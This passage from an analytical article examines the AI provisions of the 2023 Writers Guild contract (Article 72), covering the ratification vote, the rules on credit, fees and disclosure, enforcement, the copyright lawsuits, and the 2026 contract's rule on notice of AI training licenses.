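Mulroney has not said what would follow if AI learned to write well. Her first objection in 2023 was that replacing writers would harm creativity, which was easier to argue when chatbots wrote badly. If a studio could get a good script from a machine, the case for hiring a writer would have to rest more on fairness or on the value of human authorship itself. She did not address that case in her KCRW interview or her remarks to Lee.

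## The AI terms and the ratification vote

The negotiators reached a tentative agreement on Sunday 24 September 2023. That day, the negotiating committee told members in the WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) that the two sides had agreed in principle on every point but still had to finish the contract language. The guild suspended its pickets at once but told writers not to go back to work yet.

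### From agreement to ratification

On 26 September the committee, the WGA West board and the WGA East council all voted unanimously to recommend the deal, according to the WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) sent to members that day. The board and council also voted to end the strike at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 27 September, so writers returned to work before they had voted on the contract. They could still reject it, but doing so would have risked another walkout after almost five months without studio pay, and that risk probably increased the yes vote.

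Voting ran from 2 to 9 October. Stiehm and Cullen (2023), in *2023 MBA Ratified*, announced 8,435 votes in favor and 90 against, a yes vote of 98.9 percent. They did not say how many members were eligible. Axios' *Writers strike officially over, ending second-longest walkout in WGA history* (2023) put the number of writers free to return to work at more than 11,500, which would make turnout about 74 percent. The turnout figure for April's strike vote implies about 11,700 eligible members, which would make it 73 percent. About twice as many members voted as in 2020, when 4,155 voted on that year's contract, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Ratify Contract With Overwhelming 99% Majority, Ending Strike*.

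Mulroney's formal role was to vote on the deal twice, once on the committee and once on the board. The guild did not publish individual votes, but both votes were unanimous, so she supported the deal if she was present. Stiehm and Cullen, who was by then president of WGA East, signed the ratification letter. They thanked Stutzman, Keyser and Goodman by name and the rest of the committee as a group. No statement by Mulroney on the ratification appears to be on record.

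### Article 72

The AI terms form a new Article 72 of the MBA and fill about three pages of the WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that members ratified. Most of them cover generative AI but not older software, such as programs for visual effects or "operational and analytical functions".

In May the guild had proposed that AI could not write or rewrite literary material. The new contract does not include that ban, and a studio may still use AI to generate a script. Under Article 72, AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material. The companies had already argued in May that the existing contract defined a writer as a person, so this clause by itself was a small concession.

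The guild did better with its demand that AI output not count as source material. When a company gives a writer AI-generated text to work from, that text does not count as assigned material in setting the fee or as source material in deciding credit. It also cannot deprive the writer of separated rights. But the rule applies only to text that has not been "previously published or exploited", so a studio that published an AI-written novel and then hired someone to adapt it might escape it. The companies promised not to publish AI material to evade the clause, but the guild would have to prove that this was their purpose.

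In a worked example in the contract, which closely matches the Beijing heist film, a studio gives Writer A a complete AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. Writer A must receive at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra payment for working without assigned material. On the pre-strike scale, that comes to $111,694 instead of $40,622 for a rewrite. If the studio later hires Writer B to rewrite Writer A's version, it owes Writer B only the rewrite minimum, as with any other script.

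The example does not cover AI used later in the process. Suppose a studio buys a script from a human writer, has a chatbot revise it and then hires a second writer for the next draft. Article 72 does not forbid the chatbot's revision. The second writer would probably receive only a rewrite fee, because a human script already exists, and the studio would have paid for one fewer draft. The ban on AI rewriting that the guild gave up would have prevented this.

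A company must also disclose that text came from AI if the text is unpublished and the company tells the writer to base a script on it. The guild won this requirement even though it had not asked for it in May. The WGA's summary, *What We Won*, describes the duty too broadly, saying that a company must disclose whether "any material given to writer" is AI-generated or includes AI-generated material. Under the contract, an executive who gives a writer a page of AI-written notes may not have to say where they came from.

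Writers may use AI themselves, as the guild had proposed in March, and a script they write with its help still counts as literary material. In return, they must get the company's consent and follow its AI policies, and the company can refuse any use that might endanger its copyright. One writer defended this arrangement in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* as "us being open to the future", though he said every writer he knew loathed AI.

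A company cannot require writers to write with a program such as ChatGPT as a condition of employment. The guild won almost all of this demand, giving up only the right to refuse programs that do not generate text, such as plagiarism detectors. The clause may not stop a producer from informally pressuring a writer who refuses to use a chatbot, similar to the pressure Mulroney had described over free work.

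The guild gave up the ban it had sought on using scripts to train AI. It kept the right to argue that such training already violates the contract or the law, and the companies reserved their own rights in return. The clause's one example concerns writers with reserved rights under Article 16.B, which deals with television. Film writers may be able to make a similar argument, but the contract does not state it.

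In May the companies had offered annual meetings. The agreement requires each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses and plans to use generative AI.

### The rest of the deal

The guild valued the whole contract at $233 million a year, compared with $429 million for its own May proposals and $86 million for the companies' offer. By striking, the guild therefore gained about 43 percent of the difference between the two. These figures are the guild's own, and they include no separate value for the AI terms. That value would depend on what studios would have done without the terms.

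Most minimum fees rose by 5 percent, 4 percent and 3.5 percent over the three years. The guild had asked for 6, 5 and 5, and the companies had offered 4, 3 and 2.

For television writers, the new staffing rules may protect more jobs from AI than Article 72 does. A company that has ordered a season of seven to twelve episodes must employ at least five writers. The guild had wanted seven for an eight-episode season, and the companies had refused to discuss any minimum. A studio gains less from automating drafts if it has to hire five writers anyway. But the minimum does not apply when one writer writes the entire season, and that writer could use a chatbot with the company's consent.

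Screenwriters got no equivalent. The guaranteed second step does not oblige a studio to hire a screenwriter in the first place.

### How far the victory went

Brookings called the outcome a victory that secured "first-of-their-kind protections", which is a fair description of the terms on pay and credit. The companies had conceded nearly all of those terms in their August offer, so the first hundred days of the strike probably contributed more to the AI terms than the final week of bargaining did.

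Article 72 mostly sets the price of a human writer's work once a studio has decided to hire one. Studios can still use AI to generate outlines and scripts, use software to analyze the scripts they receive, and train systems on their own libraries unless a court or an arbitrator stops them.

Even that protection depends on writers knowing when they have been given AI material. A writer might recognize a clumsy AI draft, but this will get harder as the systems improve, and an executive could present a good one as a colleague's work. Hiding the source could save the studio about $71,000 on a single minimum fee, but it would break the contract, and a falsely credited script could cause trouble with the guild and over copyright.

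The guild relies partly on its members to find violations. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks writers to report any AI material they receive on a job and any request to use AI. The guild also held an online session in December 2025 to teach members about Article 72, including the disclosure rule, according to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The guild can raise suspicions at the twice-yearly meetings, and the contract preserves its right under federal labor law to seek information it needs for enforcement. These tools are useful, but none is a routine inspection of how studios develop scripts, so the guild's finding that studios were not using AI to generate written material is encouraging but not conclusive.

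The guild also tells writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings, including those on Zoom, a use that Article 72 does not mention. Writers usually pitch a story aloud and are paid when they write it down, so the guild regards a transcript as free written material. Mulroney had campaigned against similar unpaid work.

The contract does not bind outside AI companies, which never signed it. Soon after the strike, August published the guild's remarks to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. The guild told the agency that "we need public policy solutions too".

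### Enforcement and the lawsuits

The guild has promised to enforce Article 72 strongly, but little public evidence shows how the clauses work in a dispute. The guild's AI page, updated on 13 November 2026, lists letters, court briefs and endorsements of legislation, but no grievance or arbitration under the article. Studios may have complied, the guild may have settled complaints privately, or violations may have gone unnoticed.

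Most of the visible activity has concerned AI training. On 11 December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it that September. Mulroney welcomed lawsuits of this kind in her interview with Lee.

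The studios sued as copyright owners, mainly over images of their characters, and did not rely on Article 72. The lawsuits could help writers by making it more expensive for outside companies to copy films and scripts without permission, but they could also encourage those companies to buy licenses from the studios.

In November 2025 the guild also signed a brief in *Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, backing a district court's decision that training AI on copyrighted material without consent was not fair use, the legal exception that allows some copying. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. A ruling for the newspaper would strengthen copyright owners' position, but writers would still need to show that their contract gives them rights of their own.

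### The 2026 contract

The guild returned to the issue in 2026, with Mulroney as president and August as one of the committee's two co-chairs. About three weeks of talks produced an agreement on 4 April, according to WTOP's *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026). The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds one rule about training, which appears in the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026).

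A company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses literary material for training a generative AI system. If the guild asks, the company must meet with it to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any". The rule applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio does not have to give notice when it trains its own system, shares scripts with a sister company or licenses them for a private tool.

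The guild and the studios may also disagree about which licenses require notice. The WGA summary of the deal covers licenses for scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", while the contract refers only to "literary material". A studio that licensed finished films without the scripts might argue that it owed no notice. The guild could answer that a film contains its script's dialogue and story.

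The new clause gives the guild information that it could use to demand payment, bring a claim under the rights it reserved in 2023, or prepare for the next negotiation. It does not require the payment that August had called for before the talks, and it does not let writers block a license. Receiving this information is a real improvement over learning about a license from the news, but it is a small gain compared with the ban on training that the guild had sought three years earlier.

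The guild's main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, and it won contributions and transfers that it expects to add at least $321 million over four years. It also made progress on Mulroney's old causes. The guaranteed second step now covers screenwriters hired for up to 225 percent of the minimum, up from 200 percent. The guild also won a new minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one" rewrite of a high-budget film, in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing script. This could help a writer who has to start again from a human script that a chatbot has made worse, if the writer's contract calls the job a page-one rewrite.

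Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reported that members ratified the deal by 4,282 votes to 456. Opposition rose from 1 percent in 2023 to almost 10 percent. The count does not show why members voted no. AI may have been one reason, but the deal also introduced monthly health premiums for individual members and raised the limit on their out-of-pocket costs for in-network care from $1,000 to $2,500. Turnout was much lower than in 2023 but slightly higher than in 2020, so it may have been normal for a year without a strike.

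The strongest objection to the AI terms may be how long they last. The contract runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual, although the guild resisted the companies' request for five years. In 2023, Lopez thought three years was too long to wait for AI rules. Writers now have rules on fees and credit, but they have agreed to wait four years for rules on training, with little more in the meantime than a right to be told about some licenses.
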